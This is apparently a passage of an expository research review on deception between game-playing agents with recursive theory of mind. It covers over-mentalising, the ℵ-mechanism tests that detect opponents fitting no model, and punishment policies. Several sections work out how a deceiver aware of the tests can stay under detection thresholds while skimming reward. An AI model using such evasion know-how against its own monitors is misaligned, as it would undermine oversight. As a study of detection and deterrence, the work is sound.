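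The DoM(1) row player can't understand why its opponent chose Right. It believes it faces a DoM(0) player it has already deceived, who would have no reason to make that choice. It therefore attributes the choice to SoftMax randomness and doesn't protect itself, which is the same kind of mistake the deceived DoM(0) player made.

In the ultimatum game, the DoM(2) receiver also deceives. Alon and colleagues gave some receivers a minimum of 0.35 and others none. A DoM(2) receiver with no minimum refuses low offers as though its minimum were 0.35. The DoM(1) sender then believes it faces a demanding DoM(0) receiver and raises its offers. The deception works on senders with a threshold of 0.5 but has little effect on those with a threshold of 0.1, which already offer more.

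The extra level of reasoning narrows but does not close the gap between the players, because the sender still keeps at least 0.6 of each endowment.

All these gains depend on the opponent being DoM(1). An honest DoM(−1) row player also chooses Bottom if it knows the matrix is G₂. A DoM(2) column player that mistook this for a trick would choose Right and lose 2 per round, whereas a DoM(0) column player would believe the signal, choose Left and lose nothing.

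### Over-mentalising

Over-mentalising means reading strategy or malice into behaviour that is simple, random or honest. Alon and colleagues studied it by pairing DoM(2) receivers with DoM(−1) senders in the ultimatum game, running each pairing with 20 random seeds.

The DoM(2) receiver needed 5 rounds on average to recognise a sender that really was random, while a DoM(0) receiver needed 2. An opening offer well above zero convinces a DoM(0) receiver almost at once, but the DoM(2) receiver needs more evidence because it knows that a DoM(1) sender pretends to be random.

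The DoM(2) receiver lost more against threshold senders, which are the easiest opponents to exploit. It considers only DoM(1) and random senders. A threshold sender's opening offer of 0 doesn't fit a DoM(1) sender, but a random sender makes that offer one time in eleven. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random and that refusing would be pointless, so it accepts most offers.

By accepting, the DoM(2) receiver then keeps itself from correcting the mistake, because a threshold sender raises its offer only after a refusal. A DoM(0) receiver with no minimum of its own keeps refusing for about six rounds and can get a sender with a threshold of 0.5 to offer an even split. The DoM(2) receiver never refuses often enough to learn that the sender would respond to refusals. A random sender would offer 0 three times in a row only once in 1,331 games, but the receiver has no type on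 its list that explains the zeros better. To notice that even its best explanation is poor, the receiver would need a different kind of test, which the next section describes.

Alon and colleagues present these results as a possible mechanism for paranoia. The comparison fits the slow recognition of random senders, where the receiver suspects a trick that isn't there. It fits the threshold senders less well, because there the receiver becomes resigned and accepts bad offers when it could easily have pushed for better ones. Still, both errors involve a belief that prevents contrary evidence from correcting it, which Alon and colleagues connect with how people hold on to delusions.

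When Alon and colleagues raised the SoftMax temperature from 0.01 to 1.0, the DoM(2) receiver still misidentified a random sender, but it no longer saw an intention to deceive. It took the sender for a low-threshold DoM(1) sender that was choosing erratically. They conclude that a receiver comes to believe in malice only if it thinks the randomness is deliberate.

Many accounts instead attribute paranoia to a weak or faulty theory of mind. To tell the explanations apart, Alon and colleagues propose having people play the ultimatum game against computer senders that reason at different depths. They predict that people with strong paranoid tendencies will reason too deeply about simple senders but do as well as anyone else against DoM(1) deceivers. The simulations show only that the mechanism could produce such behaviour.

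### Estimating an opponent's depth

A player could avoid many of these errors by considering several depths and estimating the opponent's from its moves. Suppose a DoM(2) receiver gave equal probability to a random sender, a threshold sender and a DoM(1) sender. At a temperature of 0.01, a threshold sender almost always opens with 0, a random sender does so with a probability of 0.091, and a DoM(1) sender hardly ever does. After an opening offer of 0, the receiver's belief would be

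$$P(\text{threshold} \mid 0) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 0.091 + 0} \approx 0.92$$

It would then start refusing low offers, as a DoM(0) receiver does. Alon and colleagues suggest a remedy of this kind, using the Poisson mixture from Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy, but warn that it requires more computation. They also suggest that a player could lower its depth of reasoning once it learns that a partner isn't trying to deceive it.

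*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a model of players who estimate their opponent's level of reasoning. A level-0 player follows the frequencies of its own past actions, with some randomness. A level-1 player is certain that its opponent is level 0. Higher-level players are unsure of their opponent's level and revise their beliefs about it during the game. They predict the opponent's next move under each level they consider, weight the predictions by how likely each level seems, and choose a good response to the weighted prediction. One of the model's five parameters sets the player's own level, and another sets how strongly the player reacts to evidence about the opponent's level, so two players of the same level can adapt at different speeds.

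A player's moves don't always reveal how deeply it reasons. Suppose a level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors keeps choosing rock. A level-1 player answers with paper, a level-2 player expects paper and chooses scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and chooses rock. Rock could therefore come from a level-0 or a level-3 player. An observer at level 2 can consider only levels 0 and 1, so it would mistake the level-3 player for a level-0 player.

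Estimating an opponent's depth of reasoning corrects mistakes about shallower opponents, but the agent still doesn't consider opponents that reason as deeply as it does or deeper, and a deeper opponent can choose its moves to produce a wrong estimate. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), Alon plans to build agents that adjust their depth to both the opponent and the situation. Alon also plans to study which cues make agents change depth, since an agent might over-mentalise simply because it has mistaken a cooperative task for a competitive one.

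### How people design and catch lies

People who know they may be lied to are in a better position than the DoM(0) players, who can't consider the possibility. Oey, Schachner and Vul studied such people in *Designing good deception*, using a marble game. One player draws ten marbles from a box, sees how many are red and reports a number, which may be false. The other player sees the mix of colours in the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or calls it a lie.

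In the first experiment, an accepted report of *n* red marbles gave the reporter *n* points and the responder 10 − *n*. If the responder called a lie correctly, it gained *n* and the reporter lost *n*. If it accused an honest reporter, the reporter gained *n* and the responder lost *n*. Oey and colleagues told participants to win by as many points as possible. If *q* is the probability that the report is false, calling a lie improves the responder's expected margin when

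$$2n(2q - 1) > 10 - 2n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{2.5}{n}$$

A responder should therefore challenge a report of 8 if it thinks a lie is more than 31% likely, but should challenge a report of 3 only if that likelihood is above 83%. It should never challenge a report of 2 or less, even if it is certain the report is false. Oey and colleagues noticed this oddity and changed the payoffs for their second experiment.

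The study compared three models of how players reason about their opponents. In the first, players had no theory of mind and treated the opponent as random. As responders, they called any improbable number a lie, whether high or low. In the second, players knew exactly how their opponent behaved. In the third, the recursive model, each player assumed that the other was as rational as itself and was reasoning about it in turn. This reasoning would never end, so the model stopped it with some probability at each step and used a fixed chance of being challenged in place of further steps. A player can therefore approximate an opponent like itself by cutting the reasoning short, although it can't simulate one in full.

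The 193 students in the first experiment behaved more like players with a theory of mind. When half the marbles in the box were red, they exaggerated low draws and mostly told the truth about draws of 5 or more. As responders, they challenged high reports more often than low ones, which makes sense because only high reports benefit a liar. The evidence on low reports is limited because the opponent rarely made any.

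In the second experiment, Oey and colleagues varied the share of red marbles in the box and stopped telling participants after each round whether the other player had lied or challenged them. The 71 participants who passed the attention checks adjusted to the share of red. They challenged half the time when the reported number of red marbles was about 5.2 with a box that was 20% red, 7.3 with one that was 50% red, and 8.8 with one that was 80% red. As reporters, they began telling the truth when they drew roughly 3, 5 and 7 red marbles, respectively.

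These results show that people take a liar's incentives into account, but not that they reason recursively. Participants played against a computer program with fixed rules. When it was the reporter, it drew a second random number and reported that number if it was higher than the true one. The recursive model and the model with perfect knowledge also predicted similar behaviour, so participants may simply have learned how the program played. Removing the feedback made learning this harder, but participants still had four practice rounds and saw their total score every fifth round. Oey and colleagues suggest having people play each other.

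Outside such games, people seldom catch lies by reasoning about the liar. Top and colleagues review research showing that most people are poor at detecting deception. According to truth-default theory, people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, and they discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or new evidence. Liars sometimes give themselves away by mentioning something an honest speaker couldn't have known, which a listener can catch without reasoning more deeply than the liar.

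### When extra depth pays

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes simulations in which de Weerd and colleagues pitted agents with different depths of reasoning against each other. In repeated rock-paper-scissors and in negotiation, agents gained no significant benefit from reasoning beyond level 2. The result for the buyers and sellers was similar, although researchers number the levels differently. By Top and colleagues' count, a DoM(1) deceiver reasons at the second order because it thinks about what its victim believes about it.

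The result also depends on the setting. A later paper by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) is titled *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. A deeper model may add less in familiar situations, where a simple agent can learn from experience what usually works.

If deception benefits the deceiver and deeper reasoning protects against it, both sides have a reason to keep adding levels. Sarkadi (2023) argued that deception drives such an arms race in societies of agents and causes deeper theory of mind to emerge. Alon contrasts this with the simulations of over-mentalising, in which greater depth harmed the player that had it. The two views are compatible if the mix of opponents determines which effect is stronger, since a DoM(2) player does well among DoM(1) deceivers but badly among simple senders. The simulations with strict levels probably overstate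 the harm, because a player that also considered simple opponents would avoid some of the losses, though it would still need the extra computation.

Deeper reasoning may also fail against deceivers that a player can understand. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2023) studied agents that communicate and use theory of mind to work out whether others mean to deceive them. According to Alon and colleagues, deceivers still did well when they could exploit opponents that never varied their play, learned in biased ways or acted irrationally. An agent with one of these weaknesses can lose to a deceiver even if it judges the deceiver's intentions correctly.

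## Spotting an opponent that fits none of one's models

In the ultimatum game, a DoM(0) receiver can be almost certain that its sender is random while earning far less than a random sender would give it. This mismatch is evidence that something is wrong, but the receiver's method of updating beliefs doesn't use it. Alon and colleagues therefore add a separate set of tests, called the ℵ-mechanism (aleph). For each type it can model, the agent checks whether an opponent of that type would plausibly have produced the moves and rewards so far. If no type passes, the agent concludes that it faces an opponent it can't model.

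### What belief updating leaves out

Bayes' rule compares types with each other. Suppose an agent considers only two types, and the first would make the observed moves with a probability of one in a million and the second with a probability of one in a billion. If the agent initially thought the two types equally likely, it ends up 99.9% sure of the first. Both types explain the moves very poorly, but the agent loses that information when it rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

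*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives an example in which every type the agent considers is wrong. The opponent alternates between two actions, L and R, starting with L. The agent considers only a type that always plays R and a type that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts half the moves correctly. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the two types equally likely and assumes that each deviates from its pattern 10% of the time. After the first move it is 90% sure of the L, R, R type, and it stays that sure until the fourth move brings it back to 50%. This cycle repeats every six moves, so the agent keeps returning to 90% confidence in a wrong type however long the game lasts.

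Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that beliefs can alternate between wrong models forever if several fit the data equally well. Even if one model fits best and beliefs settle on it, it may be badly wrong about what matters to the person using it.

One repair is to add a type called "none of the above", but Gelman and Shalizi object that somebody has to decide how probable each observation is under this type, and that the choice can change the conclusions a great deal. For example, in the ultimatum game, a natural choice would be to give each of the eleven offers the same probability. The random sender already does that, so no sequence of offers could shift the receiver's belief from "random" to "none of the above" or back.

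Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking each model by simulating data from it and seeing whether the real data look like the simulations. This can discredit a model before anyone has a better one. Physicists knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems, for example, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. The agent in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) instead abandons its model only when a rival explains the data better by a set factor, so it will keep a bad model if all the rivals it knows are just as bad.

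A test can expose someone posing as a random sender by measuring some feature of the whole sequence of offers, such as how repetitive it is, and comparing that with what a random sender usually produces. A random sender is as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other particular sequence. But only 11 of the 3.1 trillion possible sequences consist of one offer repeated twelve times, so a random sender will almost never produce one of them.

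### The tests in the ℵ-mechanism

The ℵ-mechanism gives every modelled type a pass or a fail after each round, based on the opponent's moves and the agent's earnings so far.

For opponents whose moves don't depend on earlier ones, Alon and colleagues use a condition from information theory called strong typicality. The moves seen so far, $h_t$, are typical of type $\theta$ if every action $a$ satisfies

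$$\left|\hat F_{h_t}(a) - F_\theta(a)\right| \;\le\; \delta\, F_\theta(a)$$

Here $\hat F_{h_t}(a)$ is the share of rounds in which the opponent took action $a$, $F_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the type would take it, and $\delta$ sets how large a relative error the agent tolerates.

This condition is very strict in a short game with many possible moves. If $\delta$ is below 1, a sender posing as random must make each of the eleven offers at least once. Over twelve rounds, one offer must then appear twice, and its share of 2/12 is 83% above the expected 1/11, so no sequence of twelve offers can pass with $\delta$ below 0.83. Even with $\delta$ at 0.9, only about one truly random sender in 1,200 would pass. Alon and colleagues recognise that observed shares stray far from expected ones early in a game, and they let $\delta$ change from round to round.

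Strong typicality works better in the hidden-matrix game, where the column player has only three moves and should be predictable once deceived. A DoM(1) row player that has misled its opponent expects Left in nearly every round. The test tolerates error in proportion to each move's expected share, so the opponent fails it as soon as they make a move that should almost never occur. This is how a DoM(1) row player with the ℵ-mechanism notices a DoM(2) column player, who keeps choosing Right. A single random slip could also cause the opponent to fail the test.

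Many opponents react to what has happened, as a threshold sender does when the receiver refuses an offer. For these opponents, Alon and colleagues use gzip, a program that shortens files by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier copies. The agent keeps 200 simulated move sequences for each type. In every round, it extends each sequence by one move, sampled from the type's policy at that point in the real game. It then compresses the simulated sequences and the observed one. The type passes if the compression ratio of the observed sequence lies between the $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ percentiles of the simulated ratios.

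A sender that keeps repeating one offer fails this test because its sequence compresses too well. The result depends little on the size of the offers. Repeating 0, 0.1, 0.2 four times compresses about as well as repeating 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 four times, although the receiver earns nine times as much from the second pattern. Twelve moves also give a file compressor very little data, so many quite different sequences will have similar compression ratios.

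The reward check makes up for the first of these weaknesses. The agent simulates playing its own policy against each type and adds up what it would have earned. A type passes if the agent's real total lies between the $\omega$ and $1-\omega$ percentiles of the simulated totals. The agent can therefore also raise an alarm because it has earned too much. Alon and colleagues say that a designer could remove the upper limit, but might keep it because an opponent may be generous in order to set up a betrayal, like the witch in Hansel and Gretel.

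The two parameters affect the tests as follows:

| Test | A type passes if | Effect of a larger parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Strong typicality | each action's share is within a fraction δ of its expected share | looser |
| Compression | the ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles | stricter |
| Cumulative reward | the total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles | stricter |

With $\omega$ at 0.1, for example, the reward check accepts the middle 80% of simulated totals, and at 0.3 only the middle 40%. A smaller $\omega$ therefore accepts a wider range in Alon and colleagues' algorithm, although they sometimes describe a small $\omega$ as the narrow setting.

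A type that fails either the test of moves or the reward check is out for the rest of the game. If $f_t(\theta)$ is 1 for a type still in play and 0 for an excluded one, the rule is

$$f_t(\theta) = f_{t-1}(\theta) \wedge Z^1_t(\theta) \wedge Z^2_t(\theta)$$

where $Z^1_t$ is the result of the typicality or compression test, $Z^2_t$ is the result of the reward check, and $\wedge$ means "and". Alon and colleagues justify this by their assumption that an opponent's persona stays the same throughout the game. Under Bayesian updating, a type that looked unlikely in round 3 can recover by round 8, but an excluded type can't. The rule stops a deceiver from making up for a suspicious stretch by behaving well afterwards. It also means that a harmless opponent has to pass in every single round, which makes false alarms more likely as the game goes on.

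The alarm sounds only when every type is out, and the agent then switches to an out-of-belief policy, a fallback that doesn't rely on its beliefs about the opponent. Until then it plays according to its ordinary beliefs, and the algorithm as written doesn't remove excluded types from them. A receiver could be 99% sure that its sender is random, see that type fail, and carry on accepting every offer because some other type still passes. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* suggests a way around this, which is to combine all the types into one prediction and test that:

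$$\hat\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h_t)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ takes action $a$ after history $h_t$. The agent plans with the combined prediction, so a failure would show that its plans rest on a bad forecast.

In the simulations of the ultimatum game, the reward check usually detected the deceiver before the compression test did. When Alon and colleagues set a wide reward band, with $\omega$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the compression test was more likely to detect it first. Early alarms tended to come from the compression test and later ones from the reward check, as one would expect if a shortfall in reward takes several rounds to build up.

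### How much a deceiver can take unnoticed

A deceiver that wants to avoid an alarm has to keep the victim's earnings inside the reward band. To estimate how much the deceiver can still take, suppose a sender poses as random, and the receiver accepts every offer and knows the percentiles exactly.

A random sender's offers average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Twelve offers total 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so with $\omega$ at 0.1 the receiver's total can fall to about 4.6 without triggering an alarm. This lets the deceiver skim about 1.4 over the whole game. With $\omega$ at 0.3, the limit is only 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, so the deceiver can skim about 0.57.

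Without a reward check, a receiver facing a sender that always offers 0.1 would earn 4.8 less than it expects. With $\omega$ at 0.1, a sender that offers 0.4 and then 0.1 twice fails the check in the third round. The receiver has earned 0.6 by then, and about 94% of random senders would have given it more.

The total skim grows with the length of the game, but more slowly than the number of rounds. For $T$ rounds it is roughly

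$$G(T) \approx z_\omega\,\sigma\sqrt{T}, \qquad \frac{G(T)}{T} \approx \frac{z_\omega\,\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the victim's reward in one round against the imitated type, and $z_\omega$ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the lower limit.

| Rounds | Total skim, ω = 0.1 | Per round | Total skim, ω = 0.3 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
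| 12 | 1.40 | 0.117 | 0.57 | 0.048 |
| 48 | 2.81 | 0.058 | 1.15 | 0.024 |
| 1,200 | 14.0 | 0.012 | 5.7 | 0.005 |

Luck averages out over a long game, so a steady shortfall becomes easier to tell from bad luck. A hundred times as many rounds cuts the skim per round to a tenth, but detection may take a long time. With $\omega$ at 0.1, a sender that takes 0.1 per round stays hidden for about 16 rounds, longer than the games Alon and colleagues simulated. One that takes 0.01 per round stays hidden for about 1,600.

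The formula also implies that a deceiver can take more while imitating an erratic type, because $\sigma$ is larger. If the receiver's list included a sender that offers either 0 or 1 at random, a deceiver imitating it could skim about 2.2 in twelve rounds instead of 1.4. The deceiver only has to pass as one type on the list, so each addition may give it a better one to imitate. This is a drawback of the remedy for over-mentalising described earlier, in which a player considers opponents at several depths. Noisier play in general also makes deception harder to detect, and Alon and colleagues accept that their tests become less reliable when opponents behave more erratically.

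A deceived receiver can lose more than the skim, which is how much less it gets than a random sender would have given it. A receiver that believes its sender is random stops refusing low offers, so it may miss concessions it could have won by bargaining. The reward check can't reveal this loss, because a receiver facing a real random sender would have nothing to bargain for.

### Other tests of opponent models

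The ℵ-mechanism belongs to a line of work on testing models of other agents. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, several earlier agents compared the action frequencies they predicted with those observed over a window of recent moves. This comparison works poorly if the opponent's probabilities are expected to change from round to round.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for such opponents. It uses scores that measure how well a sequence of actions agrees with a hypothesis. One of their scores divides the predicted probability of each observed action by that of the most likely action in the same round, and averages the results:

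$$z_1 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \frac{\pi^*_\tau(a_\tau)}{\max_a \pi^*_\tau(a)}$$

where $\pi^*_\tau(a)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to action $a$ in round $\tau$. In an example they give, the opponent's first five actions had predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The most likely actions in those rounds had probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. None of the observed actions was impossible, so the agent can't simply rule the hypothesis out. But the score works out at 0.47, and an opponent that really followed the hypothesis would average 0.81.

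To decide whether a gap like this is too large, the agent also scores sequences simulated from the hypothesis. It uses these scores to estimate how much variation to expect by chance, and rejects the hypothesis if the real score would be very unusual. Early in an interaction, the chance variation is often lopsided, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy model it with a skewed version of the normal curve.

They first tried the test on opponents that followed random, unresponsive sequences of probabilities, in interactions of 10,000 rounds. The test's decisions were often close to 100% correct, and 50 simulated sequences were enough even with 20 possible actions. A score based only on overall frequencies did very badly, because over a long enough period all these opponents used every action about equally often. Adding either of the other scores mostly solved this problem.

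The test did worse with opponents that adapted to the agent. It usually kept correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that the agent sees only how the opponent responds to what the agent does, so it cannot detect that a hypothesis is wrong about situations that never come up. Having the agent act at random exposed it to more situations and improved the results, especially against opponents controlled by decision trees. The DoM(2) receiver in the previous section had the same problem, since it accepted most offers and never learned how a threshold sender responds to refusals.

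We can infer little from these figures about a deceiver in a twelve-round game. The interactions were more than 800 times as long, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy picked their wrong hypotheses at random, whereas a deceiver chooses its behaviour to make a particular wrong hypothesis look right.

*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) applies two tests to the same moves, a chi-squared test of their frequencies and a runs test of their order. Alon and colleagues instead test either frequency or order, depending on the kind of opponent they are modelling. Ganzfried tests both because a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each a third of the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same move, and a random player makes about 34 of them in 50 rounds.

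Ganzfried applied both tests to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The frequency test flagged 27 of them and the runs test flagged 178. Most people in this group were better at balancing their moves than at putting them in a random order, which suggests that tests of order are worth having. Ganzfried's conclusion that the 305 people neither test flagged were playing at random is too strong. Passing a test is good evidence of randomness only if a non-random player would probably have failed it, and 50 rounds may be too few for that.

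Some researchers build such tests into theories of how players learn. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), players keep their beliefs about each other fixed for a stretch of play and test them now and then. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new belief.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses a likelihood ratio test. A player finds the fixed strategy that best fits what it has seen and compares that strategy's likelihood with the likelihood of its current belief. The best-fitting strategy always fits the data at least as well as the belief does, so the player rejects the belief only if the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a threshold $c$. For each state of the game, the probability of rejecting a correct belief is at most $H e^{-c}$, where $H$ is the number of best-fitting strategies that the possible data could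 produce.

In the ultimatum game, this test would quickly catch a sender that repeats itself. Suppose the receiver believes the sender is random and gets the same offer five times. Always making that offer fits perfectly, and the logarithm of the ratio is 5 × ln 11, or about 12.0. There are 3,003 ways to distribute five offers among eleven amounts, so a threshold of about 11.0 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. The receiver would reject "random" after five rounds, even though it has no model of a DoM(1) sender. The set of all fixed strategies therefore works as a "none of the above" option, but it doesn't include strategies that change during the game, so a deceiver can still escape detection by varying its offers.

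### Masqueraders in computer security

Alon and colleagues took the idea for the ℵ-mechanism from intrusion detection. A hacker with a stolen password can log in as a legitimate user but may not behave like one. They compare the hacker to a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. The colony's guards could still recognise the parasite because it eats instead of working.

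*Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider threats, finds that most operational studies of anomaly detection for insiders used records of commands typed on Unix and Linux computers. Researchers have looked for masqueraders in these records by aligning command sequences to measure their similarity, modelling which commands tend to follow which, and compressing the data.

A security system of this kind learns what is normal from a real user's past behaviour. The players in the ultimatum game have no such records and must simulate what each type would do. This means they don't need examples of known intruders, which Alon and colleagues point out many security systems require. But relying on simulated behaviour also helps the deceiver. A hacker may know little about how the owner of an account usually works, whereas a DoM(1) sender knows exactly how a random sender behaves and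 can copy it.

### Knowing that something is missing

Economists and logicians speak of "awareness of unawareness" when someone knows there are possibilities they haven't thought of. A formal model of this has to let an agent believe it is missing something without letting it name the missing thing, because an agent that could name it would no longer be unaware of it.

The ℵ-mechanism gives an agent a simple form of this awareness. Alon and colleagues divide all possible types into those the agent can model and those it can't, which they call $\Theta_\aleph$. The agent can refer to $\Theta_\aleph$ as a whole, but it can't list the types in it or predict what they would do. It therefore can't calculate the probability that its opponent belongs to $\Theta_\aleph$, and can only find that the opponent fits none of the types it can model.

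The agent can detect that none of its models fit without knowing why. Alon and colleagues assume that the models are wrong only in their limited depth, so the agent can conclude that its opponent reasons at an unexpected level. In practice the agent might have wrong assumptions about simple opponents' goals, or the opponent might have made a random mistake. The opponent may even be shallower than expected, since a harmless DoM(0) partner could set off a strict DoM(2) agent's alarm. Modelling all the lower levels would help here too. Alon and colleagues also suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits.

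The agent also has no examples of the deceivers it wants to catch. It can simulate the types it knows and choose $\delta$ and $\omega$ so that they rarely fail, but it can't simulate an unknown deceiver to find out how often one would pass.

### What a deceiver that knows the tests can do

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the ℵ-mechanism works and can simulate it. They argue that the tests remain useful because, to profit, a deceiver must eventually depart from the behaviour it is imitating. In the simulations, the DoM(1) senders still posed as random, but they varied their offers instead of making only low ones. They kept the receiver's total inside the band until staying there would have meant making offers that didn't benefit them. Alon and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim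 at it.

A sender can satisfy both the compression test and the reward check and still take the full skim. Consider these twelve offers, which continue the earlier illustration:

0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3

The offers add up to 4.6, and the running total stays above the 10th percentile in every round. They contain no obvious repetition that gzip could compress. They wouldn't trigger the likelihood ratio test either, since the log ratio is only about 3 and the threshold for twelve offers is about 16. The opening offer of 0.5 also helps convince the receiver that the sender is random.

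The sender can also delay the skim. Because the reward check is based on the total, fair offers early leave room for very low ones later. A sender whose first nine offers average 0.5 could offer 0, 0 and 0.1 in the last three rounds and again finish with a total of 4.6. The sender has even less to fear from an alarm in the last round, because the agent has no later rounds in which to respond. A receiver in the ultimatum game can still refuse the final offer if it runs the tests before answering. In the hidden-matrix game both players move at once, so the victim sees the last move too late to respond.

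The victim estimates its percentiles from 200 simulations, so the deceiver doesn't know exactly where the limits are. But the estimated 10th percentile will usually fall between the true 8th and 12th, and a careful deceiver can leave that much margin.

A victim could make imitation harder by probing its opponent, for example by refusing a good offer to see how it responds. Alon and colleagues note that security systems need to probe their users and that the ℵ-mechanism doesn't yet do this. Probing would help most against a deceiver that imitates a responsive type, such as a threshold sender, because the deceiver would have to make real concessions to stay convincing. It would help less against a deceiver that imitates a random sender, because that deceiver would only have to ignore the refusals.

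## Punishment and other responses that deter a deceiver

When the ℵ-mechanism's alarm goes off, the victim has to respond to an opponent it can't predict. But an opponent that reasons more deeply than the victim can predict what the victim will do, and Alon and colleagues' ℵ-policy relies on this. The alarm switches the victim to an out-of-belief policy chosen to ruin the deceiver's plans. A deceiver that has simulated the victim will foresee the switch and avoid setting off the alarm.

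The depth of reasoning that lets a sender deceive also lets it foresee punishment, so threats are effective against it. They have no effect on a random sender, which can't foresee punishment.

### When a threat is strong enough

A threat deters an opponent only if the opponent expects the victim to carry it out, and only if the punishment would cost more than the deception earns. Suppose a sender in the ultimatum game has been imitating a random sender faithfully and is considering one greedy offer in round $t$ of $T$. It should hold back if

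$$g \;\le\; p\,(T-t)\,(v-m)$$

Here $g$ is the extra reward from the greedy offer, $p$ is the probability that the alarm sounds, $v$ is what the sender earns per round by continuing the faithful imitation, and $m$ is what it earns per round under punishment. If the receiver punishes by refusing everything, $m$ is zero.

A sender with a threshold of 0.1 that offers 0.5 on average values each round at 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Dropping a single offer to 0.1 gains it another 0.4. If the alarm is certain to sound, one round of refusals cancels this gain and two rounds outweigh it, so the threat deters the sender until almost the end of the game.

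For a sender with a threshold of 0.5, the same imitation is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 per round, so it has nothing to lose and the threat of refusal cannot restrain it. If the receiver's tests leave room for skimming, it has slightly more to lose: about 0.12 per round at ω = 0.1 and 0.05 at ω = 0.3, by the estimates in the previous section. Stricter tests reduce what this sender can take, but that also gives it less reason to avoid the alarm.

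### Playing safe in the hidden-matrix game

In a zero-sum game, a player can't punish its opponent by refusing to cooperate, so Alon and colleagues use the minimax policy. The agent assumes that the opponent will do as much harm as possible and chooses the action whose worst outcome is best.

Their example is the DoM(1) row player that loses 2 a round in G₁ because a DoM(2) column player sees through its deception. Once the row player's alarm sounds, it compares the worst cases:

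| G₁ | Left | Middle | Right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The row player therefore plays Top, the row that an honest DoM(−1) player would choose. If the column player kept choosing Right, it would now lose 2 a round. Its best reply is Middle, which gives both players 0. In the simulations, the DoM(2) player switched to Middle and no longer gained 2 a round. The row player doesn't recover what it lost before the alarm.

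This policy limits losses more than it deters. The row player loses nothing by adopting it, and it works even if the column player did not expect it.

An informed row player could guarantee itself more than 0 if it protected its information from the start. In G₁, it could choose one action at random before the first round, Top with probability 3/4 or Bottom with probability 1/4, and play it in every round. In G₂, it would reverse the probabilities. If the column player sees only Top, the matrix is G₁ with probability 3/4, and the column player's average loss per round is 3 for Left and 1 for Middle or Right. If it sees only Bottom, the losses for Left and Middle swap. The row player therefore wins at least 1 per round on average against a column player of any depth, even one that knows about the random choice. By the time the ℵ-mechanism's alarm is triggered, a DoM(2) column player has already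 worked out the matrix, and the row player can no longer guarantee itself more than 0.

Minimax doesn't help the receiver choose a policy in the ultimatum game, because the sender could offer 0 in every round, so every policy has the same worst case. Alon and colleagues also object that minimax doesn't account for what two players can gain from each other when their interests partly agree.

### Refusing every offer

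For the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues use a policy based on grim trigger, which cooperates until the first violation and then punishes for the rest of the game. After the alarm, the receiver refuses every offer, so both players get nothing.

They simulated this with five values of δ and five of ω. At δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's was more than 40% lower than in the game without the ℵ-mechanism. The two kinds of DoM(1) sender responded differently to the threat.

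The sender with a threshold of 0.5 was mostly unwilling to make offers that the tests would accept. It did so only when both parameters were low, and otherwise set off the alarm quickly, as one would expect of a sender with nothing to lose. The receiver's average payoff was below 0.1 a round, Alon and colleagues' benchmark for a deceived receiver, except when δ and ω were both 0.1.

The sender with a threshold of 0.1 adapted its disguise to the tests and triggered the alarm only when staying within the limits was no longer worthwhile. At δ = 0.3 and ω = 0.3, this happened after six rounds. Most settings gave the receiver more than 0.1 a round, and the best gave about 0.2. But Alon and colleagues say that some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with the game without the mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark that most settings beat.

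The fall in the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's is a poor measure of how much the receiver benefits. If a sender offers 0.1 for twelve rounds and the receiver always accepts, the sender keeps 10.8 and the receiver gets 1.2, a ratio of 9. If the sender offers 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 before the alarm ends the game, the sender keeps 2.4 and the receiver gets 0.6, a ratio of 4. The ratio is 56% lower in the second game, but the receiver earns half as much. In the 2024 version of the paper, Alon and colleagues describe the outcome as fairer "if potentially less lucrative".

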